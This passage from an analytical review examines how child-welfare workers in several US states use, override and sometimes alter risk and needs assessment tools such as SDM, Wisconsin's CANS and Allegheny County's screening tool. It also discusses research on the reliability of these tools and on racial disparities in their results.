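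In both states, some workers decided first and completed the form afterwards. Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys found in their fieldwork in Queensland, Australia, that workers often did the same with SDM tools. Bosk cites a study from 2000 in which workers in Illinois inflated risk scores to get services for their clients. In Wisconsin, workers have altered scores for children's needs because payments depended on them.

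Workers who form an opinion before seeing the score are not necessarily misusing the tool, because they have an independent judgement to compare with it, and a mismatch could be a reason to look at the case again. Workers like Matt in State A treated a mismatch as a mistake in the form, while most people in State B seem not to have looked for a mismatch.

### Two theories of knowledge and no instructions

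Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The goldilocks problem*, trace both states' difficulties to the tool's design. They argue that it contains an "implicit epistemological conflict" between actuarial and clinical decision-making and offers "very little guidance" on how to reconcile the two. Each state therefore has to write its own policy for cases where the score and the caseworker's judgment differ. On this account, differences in how people use the tool stem from its design and state policy, not from individual workers' need for more training.

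The item about a caregiver's own childhood shows how the two theories of knowledge differ. The actuarial view is based on how often parents with that history have come back to the agency, while the clinical view is based on what the history means for this parent, who may have had therapy and resolved to treat her own children differently. The form adds two points for the history whether or not she has done so.

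Bosk supports the clinical view with studies in which between 18% and 40% of people who suffered abuse as children went on to abuse their own children. Although most did not, a history of abuse can still be a useful predictor if the rate is lower among parents without that history. The figures are a good reason not to treat the history as decisive in any one family, but they do not show that it should be removed from the form.

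Megan Feely made a more practical point in *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a UConn Today article about the research. A score is a "hard number", and the developers do not explain how to combine it with the qualitative information that workers are used to weighing. A worker can in principle combine the two, as in the example of the boy with a bruise, but only if they know the probability behind the score. Workers in State A saw only a level such as "high". The lack of instructions therefore seems a bigger problem than any clash between theories of knowledge.

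The tool's developers would reply that State A used it wrongly. The Children's Research Center states that SDM assessments "do not MAKE decisions" (capitals in the original). It advises agencies to test each result against the family's perspective and the worker's clinical judgement, and to resolve any differences through discussion, using the model as a framework. Eileen Gambrill and Aron Shlonsky, who favour evidence-based tools, wrote in 2001 that no tool can cover everything, and that a worker or supervisor should be able to override one for good cause. Bosk, who quotes both statements, agrees that State A's policy went against the original design.

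The reply is fair about State A's law, since the developers did not tell the state to forbid downward overrides. It is a weaker answer to the criticism that guidance is missing. Advice to keep talking leaves unclear what counts as good cause, and who decides if the worker and supervisor still disagree. Workers and supervisors in State B talked plenty, but the score usually played no part in their discussions.

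Supporters of the tool have a stronger answer to Bosk's proposal to add more context to the items. For example, Bosk suggests adding a question after the one about the number of children, asking whether the parent feels overwhelmed by their needs. But by Bosk's account, workers tend to agree on the number and ages of children and differ on questions that need interpretation. The new question might capture something important about the family, but it would probably make the scores less reliable.

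Some of the conflict may be about values rather than knowledge. In *Protecting Children, Preserving Families*, Scherz (2011) argued that risk assessment tools in American child protection lacked a clear directive, and that they hid unresolved conflicts of values by appearing technical and orderly. The system is supposed both to protect children and to keep families together. State A's override rule favours protection, because it lets workers raise a risk level but not lower it. Two people who agreed about a family's risk could still disagree about that rule, depending on how they weighed the harm of leaving a child in danger against the harm of an unnecessary removal.

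### Whether overrides improve the prediction

Bosk (2016) argues in *What Counts?* that a rule allowing only upward overrides probably leads State A to overestimate risk. Workers there estimated that about half of the complaints they rejected had scored as high risk. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the form predicts future abuse or neglect, and a family can be at high risk of that even if the latest complaint is false. Researchers would have to follow the families over time to find out whether the risk levels are too high.

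Overrides can also make the levels more or less accurate, depending on which families workers choose. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of families at the moderate level and 40% of those at the high level will have another confirmed case of abuse or neglect. A worker who moves a family from moderate to high has in effect changed the forecast from 20% to 40%. A common measure of forecasting error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. By that measure, upward overrides help only if more than 30% of the families moved have another confirmed case, which is one and a half times the average rate for the moderate level. Workers who picked families at random would move a group with a rate of 20% and make the levels less accurate. Downward overrides from high to moderate would help only if the families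 moved had a rate below 30%.

There is reason to doubt that workers can usually pick out such families. In the study by Dorsey, Mustillo and Farmer, caseworkers' risk ratings were only slightly better than guessing. Bosk also cites research in which unsure workers tended to escalate cases, which suggests that some upward overrides would reflect the worker's uncertainty more than the family's level of risk. But those findings concern workers' judgements in general, and a worker who overrides a score may have an unusually good reason, such as a threat the form does not cover. The form is not always a good standard either. Bosk cites a 2004 evaluation of Minnesota's SDM risk assessment that raised doubts about how clearly it separated low-risk from high-risk families.

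Even a study that followed overridden families would be hard to interpret, because the risk level changes what the agency does. In State A, a caseworker visits a high-risk family four times a month and a low-risk family once. After an upward override, the extra visits might prevent abuse, making a correct override look mistaken. They might also uncover problems that fewer visits would have missed, so that a mistaken override looks correct.

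An official override leaves both the original level and the worker's reason on file, so an agency can later check which was closer to the truth. If workers adjust the answers instead, the file contains only a score that appears to come from the form, and researchers who later tested that score would partly be testing the workers' opinions. The error could also spread, because *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that agencies often feed risk assessments into more complex algorithms and warns that workers' biases may become embedded in the resulting scores.

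Bosk recommends letting workers raise or lower the risk level, with a written explanation and review by a committee of supervisors, administrators and specialists. Allegheny County already lets supervisors override its model's default recommendations in either direction. In State A, such a rule would give workers like William a legitimate way to disagree with the form and would leave a record of how often they were right. It would also take time from agencies that have little to spare, and Bosk says researchers still need to test whether combining scores with this kind of reflection works.

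## A Wisconsin agency with four tools

Some of the workers Bosk interviewed changed the answers on a form when they disagreed with the result. Saxena and colleagues found workers doing the same at a Wisconsin agency, where the form helped set foster parents' pay. The claim about uncertainty and unreliable decisions in their 2021 paper comes from earlier literature, so the paper's own fieldwork can partly test it.

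The agency, SaintA (now Wellpoint Care Network), is a private non-profit that works under contract to Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families (DCF). At the time it served about 900 families and 1,300 children. State investigators refer a family to it only after confirming abuse or neglect, so its workers don't decide whether to investigate. They arrange services, find foster homes and advise the court on whether a child should go home.

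### Who took part and what the researchers counted

Between August 2019 and March 2020, Devansh Saxena sat in on 55 of the agency's meetings. Fifteen were planning meetings, held within 45 days of a case's arrival. The other 40 were "permanency consultations", in which staff discuss how to return a child to the parents or find an adoptive family or guardian. He also interviewed 20 staff members. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Shion Guha extended the fieldwork to two years and 80 meetings. But the 20 interviewees in the two papers appear to be the same people, and some of the quotations are identical, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

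Only two of the 20 participants were case managers, who visit the families and do much of the form-filling. The rest were eight supervisors, five permanency consultants and their supervisor, a programme director, two data specialists and a therapist. Half had at least 12 years' experience, although most case managers leave within two years. Saxena and Guha chose experienced staff because they could explain more about the system, but they may also be unusually sure of their own judgement. The programme director said that new recruits, mostly recent graduates, were "happy to trust the machine". Had Saxena and Guha included more new recruits, they might have found more doubt about what to do with a tool's output, or more willingness to accept it.

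The researchers sorted the interviewees' comments under human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making, each of which has three parts. Discretion, for example, covers professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb. For each tool, they counted how many interviewees described a good or bad effect on each part. One of the nine parts is "degree of uncertainty", which mostly refers to how far a tool's result leaves out facts that workers consider important. These counts show how common a complaint was among 20 people, but not how often a tool changed a decision. A few of the percentages in the 2021 paper also do not match the number of people given beside them. The researchers did not give two workers the same case to see whether they agreed, or compare the agency with a similar one that lacked the tools.

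| Tool | What staff enter | What comes out | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) | Ratings of a child's needs and strengths | A mental health screen, a level of need and a payment | Services, choice of foster home, foster parents' pay |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool | Warning signs in a child over ten | An instruction to keep watching or to refer | Whether a specialist team takes the case |
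| Legal Permanency Status tool | The team's view of the child's placement and of any obstacles | A rating of good, fair or poor | The state's tracking of placements |
| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | The team's scores in seven areas | Seven scores to follow over time, with no total | The plan for the family |

None of the four tools produces a risk score. Saxena and colleagues call CANS "predictive" because it converts ratings into a fixed result, but it rates needs that a child already has. The fieldwork therefore shows how workers deal with a tool whose output they disagree with, and applies to risk scores only by analogy. One permanency consultant did comment on risk scores directly. She said it would help to know which other services a family had used, but said of a score, "I don't even know what to do with the score." Her remark fits the claim that risk scores can add uncertainty,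 but it is only one person's view.

### How a needs assessment came to set foster parents' pay

The psychologist John Lyons designed CANS to help the people around a child agree on the child's needs and plan services. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, CANS has 104 items in eight areas. Staff rate each item from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 marks a need that requires action.

Wisconsin law required DCF to write rules for monthly foster-care rates that reflected the child's needs and the level of care the foster home could provide. It also required a standard tool for assessing those needs. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule* names CANS as the tool and refers to substantial research on its reliability and validity. That research is a good reason to use CANS for planning care, but a weaker reason to use it for setting pay, because people may fill in a form differently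 once someone's income depends on it.

Wisconsin DCF (2011) explained the payment in a letter to foster parents. A caseworker would complete CANS within 30 days of a child's placement in a foster home, and again every six months. A computer would count the relevant items rated 2 or 3 and multiply the number by $5.50 to calculate a supplement to the basic rate, which depended on the child's age. For a child with 12 such items, the supplement would be $66. If the caseworker raised four more items from 1 to 2, it would rise to $88, but raising an item from 2 to 3 would add nothing. The computer would also use the ratings to recommend a level of care and show whether the child should see a mental health professional.

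A caseworker who changed a rating to increase the payment could therefore also change the child's treatment or placement. By 2018 agencies generally could not enter a foster-care rate until someone had completed CANS, according to Wisconsin DCF's *Child & Adolescent Needs & Strengths (CANS) and Rate Setting F.A.Q* (2018). Two data specialists at SaintA said that submitting CANS on time counted in caseworkers' annual performance reviews. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees called CANS the "rate-setting tool".

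### What payment did to the scores

Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said that caseworkers altered CANS ratings to get foster parents more money. They attributed this to a low basic rate and a shortage of foster homes. Some foster parents had ended placements because they could not afford to continue, and moving from home to home is bad for children. Some foster parents also pushed for higher payments. One supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for a previous child and expected the same for the next.

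Some ratings were probably too high before a caseworker changed anything. To complete CANS properly, a caseworker should speak to teachers and others who know the child. Because of high caseloads, many spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial reason to exaggerate the child's behaviour problems.

The incentive also worked against good care. If foster parents took a child to therapy and helped the child settle, the ratings could fall at the next assessment and reduce the payment. A supervisor said that some of the most active foster parents received half as much as others who made no effort. The agency also used the ratings to track children's mental health. Its therapist objected that children's behaviour often gets worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to deal with what happened to them, so a higher rating is not necessarily a bad sign.

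Some of these problems may come from how people used CANS rather than from its rules. Wisconsin DCF's *CANS Desk Guide* (2023) instructs staff to rate "the child, not the child in services". A need still counts if the child is doing well only because of support that must continue. Staff may look further back than the usual 30 days when that is in the child's interest. One permanency consultant told Saxena that she raised scores in advance for a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays, because CANS had no way to account for this. Under the guide, she could probably have counted the earlier episodes openly. The guide postdates the first round of fieldwork, so the rules may have been less clear at the time of that fieldwork.

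It is also hard to tell how much the altered ratings changed payments. At the 2011 multiplier, a supplement based on all 104 items would be $572. Adding the highest basic rate that Wisconsin DCF set for 2026, $586 a month, would bring the total to $1,158, well below the $1,500 in the supervisor's example. The state may have raised the multiplier since 2011, or much of the $1,500 may have come from the "exceptional rate", a separate payment that the agency sets. Data specialists showed the researchers cases in which payments kept rising because of altered ratings, but neither paper reports the amounts.

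The exceptional rate was also a legitimate way to pay a foster family more. A supervisor said caseworkers could request it to cover things like transport and therapy, but it needed approval and they rarely thought of it until CANS was due the next day. Foster parents may also ask for a new rate or appeal, according to Wisconsin DCF (2025). If caseworkers often change ratings mainly because it is quicker, making the exceptional rate easier to request might reduce the practice. Removing the link between CANS and pay would address the cause more directly. But the link remains in Wisconsin, and California has adopted a similar one. The Alliance for Children's Rights' *Engaging the Child and Family Team and Completing the CANS* describes a 2024 California law that sorts foster children into payment tiers based on their CANS results.

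These caseworkers do not seem to have been in doubt, since they knew what payment they wanted and worked backwards to the ratings. The clearest damage was to validity, because a high rating might reflect a child's needs, a foster parent's demands or both. Reliability probably suffered too, since the result could depend on how hard a foster parent pushed. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS in which therapists, who were paid to provide treatment, were more likely to find mental health needs than caseworkers, who had to find a provider for every need they recorded. This suggests that raters disagreed, but incentives and training explain the disagreement better than any difficulty in combining a score with clinical judgement.

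### Repair work

Saxena and Guha call what the caseworkers did "repair work", a term from the technology scholar Steven Jackson. They mean the extra labour of making a tool serve families when its output does not fit. The programme director objected to calling this gaming. She saw CANS as a policy like any other, and said staff "bend it however necessary" to make it work for people.

Staff had to fix problems with placements as well as payments. Wisconsin certifies foster homes from Level 1 to Level 5, and CANS recommends a level based on the child's needs. CANS might recommend a residential care centre for a child with severe needs when none had room. Staff then changed the ratings until the recommendation matched a group home or foster home with space, even if that home was not equipped for the child. Safety codes could also rule out relatives who could not afford to bring their homes up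 to standard, which left even fewer places.

Most interviewees spoke as if they had to follow the recommended level, but the state's documents are less strict. The 2011 letter and the later guide both let an agency place a child in a home with a lower certification level if it records an exception and explains what extra support it will provide. Like an override, an exception leaves a record, whereas altered ratings make it look as though the child needed only the level of care that was available. The state therefore cannot use altered ratings to see how many more specialist homes it needs.

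Experienced colleagues showed new caseworkers how to change ratings without attracting attention. The agency trained and certified everyone to complete CANS but did not teach them what to do when the result conflicted with a family's situation. Eight interviewees did not think that altering the ratings was unethical, which is understandable if the alternative was for a child to lose a good home. But twelve interviewees said that inflated ratings led to children receiving unnecessary services. For example, a case manager described a child in therapy who was asked why he was so sad and replied that he was not.

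### The trafficking checklist and the permanency rating

Staff had much less room to adjust the result of the Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool, which the state requires and the agency routinely used for foster children over ten. Staff check for "at-risk", "high-risk" and "confirmed" signs, such as unexplained money or clothes, travel to unusual places, and refusing to talk about an older partner. The team keeps watching a child with one or two at-risk signs. It must refer a child with three at-risk signs, or a single high-risk or confirmed sign, to a specialist anti-trafficking team.

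Fourteen interviewees said the tool had taught staff to notice signs they would otherwise have missed, but 15 said it left out important context. One case manager worked with a teenager who had a long-term boyfriend. After looking at the tool, colleagues asked, "Is that her boyfriend or her pimp?" The case manager knew the girl well and did not think a referral was necessary. A supervisor had to refer a 12-year-old boy even though the team already knew about his earlier sexual trauma and thought it explained his behaviour. A referral can also do some harm, because a new case manager from the specialist team replaces one the child may have come to trust.

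In these cases the tool and clinical judgement clearly disagreed, and the rule required staff to follow the tool. The staff were frustrated, but they don't seem to have been unsure. If everyone records the same signs, a fixed threshold should also make referrals more consistent. It is harder to tell whether the threshold is too low. A supervisor on the specialist team complained that a flood of unnecessary referrals left less time for children who needed help. But trafficking is so serious that many false alarms may be worth accepting to find one more victim, and a worker who is confident about a child can be wrong. To set the threshold well, the agency would need to know how many referred children were being trafficked and how many victims it had failed to refer, but Saxena and colleagues report neither number.

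The Legal Permanency Status tool provides the most direct evidence of disagreement. Teams used it at all 40 permanency consultations to rate the child's current placement as good, fair or poor. Thirteen interviewees complained that the definitions were vague and that the same facts could get different ratings depending on who was in the room. A consultant pointed out that a placement might become "good" simply because the court had set a hearing date, although the child could still wait three years for a permanent home.

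This unreliability came from categories that were too vague for teams to apply in the same way. Teams did not have to reconcile two assessments, since their own judgement was the only input. The consequences for families were probably small. In 35 of the 40 meetings, the team filled in the tool near the end as a formality, and judges and prosecutors had more say than the agency over where a child would live permanently. The ratings matter more to the state, which uses them to monitor placements and the obstacles to permanent homes.

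### Why the agency's own tool was popular

SaintA developed the fourth tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), itself. It is based on trauma-informed care, an approach in which staff look for the effects of past harm behind a person's behaviour. At each meeting, the team discusses and scores seven areas:

- what the child has been through (prevalence)
- how it has affected the child (impact)
- whether carers understand the link between the trauma and the child's behaviour (perspective shift)
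- what upsets the child and what helps (regulation)
- the child's relationships
- the child's sense of identity and purpose (reasons to be)
- what support the carers have (caregiver capacity)

The computer does not combine the scores into a recommendation. Supervisors follow each score over time. If the regulation score falls, for example, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do. Teams can also focus on what matters most in each case. They spent more time on past trauma and its effects when a child had just come into care, and talked more about regulation and sense of identity when a child had moved several times.

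Saxena and colleagues consider 7ei a success because it supported workers' judgement instead of replacing it. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees valued the open discussion, and 16 said the tool helped them deal with uncertainty. For each of the other three tools, between 13 and 15 interviewees said it made uncertainty worse. One case manager liked that 7ei guided her thinking "but doesn't tell me what to do". 7ei also gave new staff regular practice in working through a case with experienced colleagues.

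The agency had to invest heavily to get this result. It gave staff continuing training in trauma-informed care and access to clinical supervisors, a specialist in supporting carers and a national expert, Bruce Perry. It set up a regular meeting for using the tool, and trained one member of each team in the scoring rules so the others could concentrate on the discussion. A $450,000 grant from the Greater Milwaukee Foundation supported the wider programme and its evaluation, according to Wellpoint Care Network's *Trauma Informed Care Positively Impacts Child Welfare Outcomes* (2022). Even so, 11 interviewees said that 7ei added to an already heavy workload. Some were also frustrated when a family made progress but the prosecutor still opposed reunification because of something in the parents' past.

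7ei's popularity is weaker evidence about its design than it may seem, because CANS was compulsory and determined foster parents' pay, while 7ei was the agency's own tool and didn't affect anyone's income. If the state had based pay on 7ei, the same pressure might have distorted its scores. The agency's leaders seem to have understood this danger. They refused to combine the seven scores into one index because people would be more likely to manipulate it.

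Staff also believed that 7ei improved results for children, and in meetings they often mentioned "the study" that they said proved it. Of the people interviewed, only the programme director could find it. It was probably *Trauma-responsive child welfare services* (Topitzes, Grove and colleagues, 2019), an evaluation of a programme at a private Midwestern agency. According to Wellpoint's summary, the programme can help children stay in one home and reach a permanent one. But the programme combined training, assessment, case planning and consultation, so these results cannot show how much the scoring tool contributed. The training and the extra time with experienced colleagues might have worked just as well with a plain list of topics instead of the tool.

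Staff also had less to reconcile, because the 7ei scores come from the team's own discussion and can't diverge from its judgement the way an independent model's score can. This may be comfortable for the team, but it removes a possible check. If everyone has misunderstood a family, their seven scores will probably reflect that misunderstanding.

### A risk form and case notes about the same families

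A caseworker's ratings of a family can differ from that caseworker's own notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* used data on 2,000 cases from Washington State, where caseworkers had rated families on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) and written notes. Earlier researchers had converted the notes into numerical codes. Saxena, Guha and two co-authors compared these codes with the ratings on items that appeared in both.

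| Item | Notes describe a risk but the form does not | Form shows a risk but the notes do not |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Caregiver does not recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

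The middle column gives the share of cases with a risk described in the notes for which the form showed none. The last column gives the share of cases with no risk described in the notes for which the form showed at least a moderate one. Anyone who relied on the form alone would therefore miss nearly a third of the unsafe homes described in the notes and 27.2% of the cases of economic hardship.

According to the paper, these percentages do not measure the form's accuracy. A worker might record serious sexual abuse on the form but write in the notes that the child was now safe because a parent had acted. Workers may also have completed the two records at different times, or the earlier researchers may have miscoded some notes. The 45.4% may partly reflect young children, who cannot protect themselves even in a safe home. The mismatches show that a form can omit information its author had,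 so later readers have reason to check both records. They do not show a conflict between clinical judgement and an independent score, because one worker usually produced both records.

The researchers also built a statistical model to find which items best predicted the overall level of risk. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest effect. Each extra point of concern about cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk by 1.52, and each extra point about the caregiver's stress multiplied them by 1.41. Caseworkers rated both items without input from the parents. The researchers argue that a poor rating for cooperation may reflect how the worker approached the family as much as the family itself.

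That is a fair warning to anyone who trains a model on such forms, because a bad relationship with one caseworker could count against a parent permanently. Cooperation may still be relevant to a child's safety, since parents who refuse all help may be more dangerous on average. The overall level of risk in these data seems to be the caseworker's own rating, so the model mainly shows which concerns caseworkers associated with each other.

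Risk can also change after a worker fills in a form. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,391 notes on 462 families at an agency in the same child-welfare system as SaintA. The researchers used a program to find 19 topics, each a group of words that tend to occur together, and sorted them into risks, protective factors, wider problems such as housing, and procedures such as court hearings. They divided the notes on the families with the most contact into ten equal parts to see how the topics changed during a case. Discussion of risks, wider problems and procedures tended to rise and fall together.

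Some possible reasons appear in the notes. One couple missed supervised visits with their son because they were trying to find stable housing, which they also needed to get him back. In another case, a mother reported rodents in her home, and the caseworker called the landlord but then carried out a safety assessment that put the problem on the mother's record. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the system itself can add to a family's risks, and that no estimate from a single date gives a complete picture.

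Specific cases in the notes support the first conclusion, but a word count cannot measure how much danger a child was in. For example, a caseworker may write more about court simply because a hearing is coming up. The second conclusion matters most for decisions that a team revisits for months, such as whether a child can go home. A call screener makes a single decision, so an estimate may be useful even if the family's situation later changes.

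## How call screeners in Allegheny County use a risk score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, unlike staff at the Wisconsin agency, have to weigh a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool against their own view of a family. Researchers have watched them use the tool and analysed tens of thousands of their decisions.

### What appears on the screen

The screener runs the tool and then recommends a decision to a supervisor. The model uses records on everyone named in the referral, including parents, other children and alleged perpetrators (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026). The records cover earlier referrals, the courts, the county jail and the child's birth. Screeners can look up these records themselves, but they may not know how much weight to give each fact. The model does not use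 race as an input. It scores each child in the home separately, and the screener sees only the highest score.

When the high-risk or low-risk protocol applies, the screener sees a message instead of a number. Overriding the high-risk default to screen out a referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval and a written reason, while screening in a low-risk referral takes no special approval. As with State A's override rule, it is easier to override the tool to increase intervention than to reduce it.

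The county has changed the model and the protocols several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1 predicts both re-referral and removal. A removal score of 18 or more sets the default to screen in. |
| November 2018 | Version 2 predicts only removal and no longer uses welfare records. The first low-risk protocol covers scores below 10 if every child is over 11. |
| July 2019 | Version 3 comes into use. |
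| October 2019 | The low-risk protocol expands to scores of 12 or less if every child is at least seven. |

In an article revised in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues describe version 3 as the most recent. Since 2018 the model has also used the broad type of allegation, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse", which the screener picks from a list. So Allegheny's score, unlike the Colorado scores, reflects a little of what the caller said, but none of the details.

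Design choices like these affect which families get a visit, even though they can look technical. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, argued that they are policy decisions. For example, a family with a score of 11 and an eight-year-old child had no default before the October 2019 change, but afterwards the default was to screen them out. In its 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services responded to several other criticisms of the tool but did not mention the audit.

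### What screeners knew about the model

In July 2021 researchers, most of them from Carnegie Mellon University, visited the hotline office twice. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports what nine call screeners and four supervisors did and said. The researchers observed 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation that used the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from interviews.

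Most of the staff had used the tool for years and remembered some basic training on how to run it, but they knew little about how it worked. The county had published detailed documents about the model online, but it told screeners very little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The screen shows no reasons for a score.

Screeners therefore came up with their own theories. They guessed scores before running the tool and discussed surprising ones with colleagues. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

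| What many staff believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: some criminal and substance-abuse records raise it, but a record of neurotic disorders lowers it slightly |
| More people on the referral raise the score | Partly correct: more parents or alleged perpetrators raise it, but more children lower it |
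| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
| The new allegation makes little difference | Doubtful: the type of allegation has counted since 2018 |

Call screeners' theories about what affected the risk score were mostly broadly correct, but it is unclear whether they knew how large each effect was. One screener said that allegations had no effect, then saw a score rise after new ones were entered. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when the tool was run a second time, with no apparent change in the data. Experiences like these led some staff to distrust the tool.

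Staff used these theories to decide whether a score was too high or too low. A screener who thinks a high score comes from divorced parents repeatedly reporting each other will probably discount it, while a colleague without that theory may accept it. These differences can divide a team when a score is surprising. Discussion may reduce them. Staff in the open-plan office often talked through difficult scores, although the official procedure assigns each referral to one screener and one supervisor.

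People also thought about the score when they entered data, despite the secrecy. One participant believed that the type of allegation affected the score and was reluctant to "go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise it unfairly. This participant was guessing, unlike the workers in State A who changed their answers, who knew what was on their form.

In its 2024 review, Allegheny County accepted that screeners understood little about how the tool calculates its scores and had sometimes drawn wrong conclusions. It planned a training module for new staff and feedback on their overrides. It also said the screeners' scepticism should be considered alongside the extensive research on errors in human judgement. That is fair when deciding how much to trust their views of the tool's accuracy, but it doesn't justify keeping them from knowing what the score includes.

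### A two-year forecast and tonight's call

The model estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, but the screeners mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. They asked callers whether there was food in the house, whether a parent was using drugs, and whether anyone had left the child alone. Some thought a long-term forecast should not affect the decision. Others were willing to consider it but did not know how. The designers had chosen the longer period to make screeners think beyond immediate danger, but Kawakami and colleagues found that nobody had made clear how to weigh long-term risk alongside immediate safety.

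Screeners also objected to removal as a proxy outcome. One said the agency's involvement inevitably raises the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. Another said many children enter foster care because of conflict with their parents, not abuse. The researchers did not check that claim against the county's records.

In several cases, clinical judgement differed from the score. In one, the score seemed high mainly because the referral included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other immediate danger and overrode the tool. In another, the score was low, but staff screened the referral in because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative the tool had not considered. Staff had good reasons for both decisions, because they knew something important that the score left out.

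The screeners' reasons were weaker when they discounted facts the model already included. One screener dismissed a parent's criminal record because it was over ten years old and the parent seemed to have "started a new life". The screener may have been right about that parent, but the model's weights are based on what happened to thousands of families, including some whose parents had also seemed to change. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the families afterwards, so they could not tell whether such adjustments help.

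### Pressure to agree, and help with doubtful cases

A county analytics team met each month about how often staff had overridden the high-risk protocol. Nobody interviewed knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but some felt they had gone over an unspoken one. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgement. Overrides also required extra writing. The form had space for comments on the score, but staff said any reply usually explained why the score was right, and some had stopped commenting.

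Supervisors also faced pressure from investigators, who complained about having to visit families who did not seem to need it. A supervisor who had screened in such a family because of the protocol could not easily explain why, since investigators never see the score. Hiding the score probably makes investigators' findings more independent, but it also keeps them from knowing which visits the tool prompted.

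Supervisors still overrode the tool despite the pressure. Between August 2016 and May 2018, they screened out 21% of the children whose scores made screening in the default, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). But in interviews several years later, staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had.

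Most of the screeners described the score as a minor influence, and one said that it had never changed a recommendation. But the researchers then saw the same screener change a recommendation from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, although it was not high enough to trigger the protocol. "I have to recommend it," the screener said. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be cautious about what people say they do with a score.

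It also suggests how a score can affect a decision without making the worker less sure. The screener seems to have known what to do and felt obliged to do it. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were already uncertain. One supervisor gave the example of a doubtful referral that she felt confident screening in once she saw a high score. One screener found the score useful in cases such as a dirty home, where a personal or cultural bias might affect the decision. Another followed it more when in a hurry.

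Scores from about 10 to 14 were less helpful. Staff found them hard to interpret and generally disregarded them, and one screener said these "yellow reports" drove supervisors crazy. When a worker is uncertain, a middling score doesn't clearly favor either decision, and it comes with no explanation that might help. The radiologists had similar trouble with mid-range predictions.

These interviews partly support the claim by Saxena and colleagues. Staff were often unsure how the tool worked or what a mid-range score meant, but when they were unsure about a decision, a clear score could settle it.

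### Screeners compared with the tool alone

Cheng and colleagues used the county's records to ask what would have happened if the tool had made every decision alone. They assumed it would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more, the range that version 1 labelled "high risk", and screen out the rest. They compared these hypothetical decisions with those staff made with the tool's help. Because a software fault had shown staff some wrong scores, the researchers used corrected ones.

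According to the study's abstract, workers reduced the disparity between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. These figures are percentage-point differences between the two groups' screen-in rates. The 20-point gap is for a hypothetical policy, so the figures do not mean that the gap fell from 20 to 9 points after the county introduced the tool.

The figures also changed soon after publication. In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data and exclusion rules for its own analysis. In the original data, one child could have several identification numbers. The county supplied a more reliable identifier and a better marker for referrals that the tool could not have affected because the family already had an open case. The new rules also excluded referrals from truancy courts. Counting one record for each child in each referral, the number of records from after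 the tool's introduction fell from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Stapleton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% (gap of 20 points) | 67.9% and 50.0% (17.9 points) |
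| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% and 52.8% (9 points) | 50.2% and 43.1% (7.1 points) |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% and 41.2% (11.3 points) | 50.5% and 42.7% (7.8 points) |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The revised figures are better to cite, and the research group GroupLens uses them in its own summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The main result hardly changed, since the racial gap was still about 11 points smaller for staff using the tool than for the tool alone. But the apparent improvement since the tool's introduction shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, and the accuracy comparison reversed.

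Cheng and colleagues suggest that staff narrowed the gap by correcting for the tool's limitations. Six screeners and three supervisors said that it scored families with a lot of recorded contact with public services too high and those with little too low. Black families have more such contact on average, so correcting for this would tend to reduce the gap. One screener wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Five screeners also considered whether racial bias had affected who reported a family. One described a dentist who had not reported a 15-year-old boy's badly neglected teeth, and believed this was because the boy was white. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome", and most staff said they did not base decisions on race.

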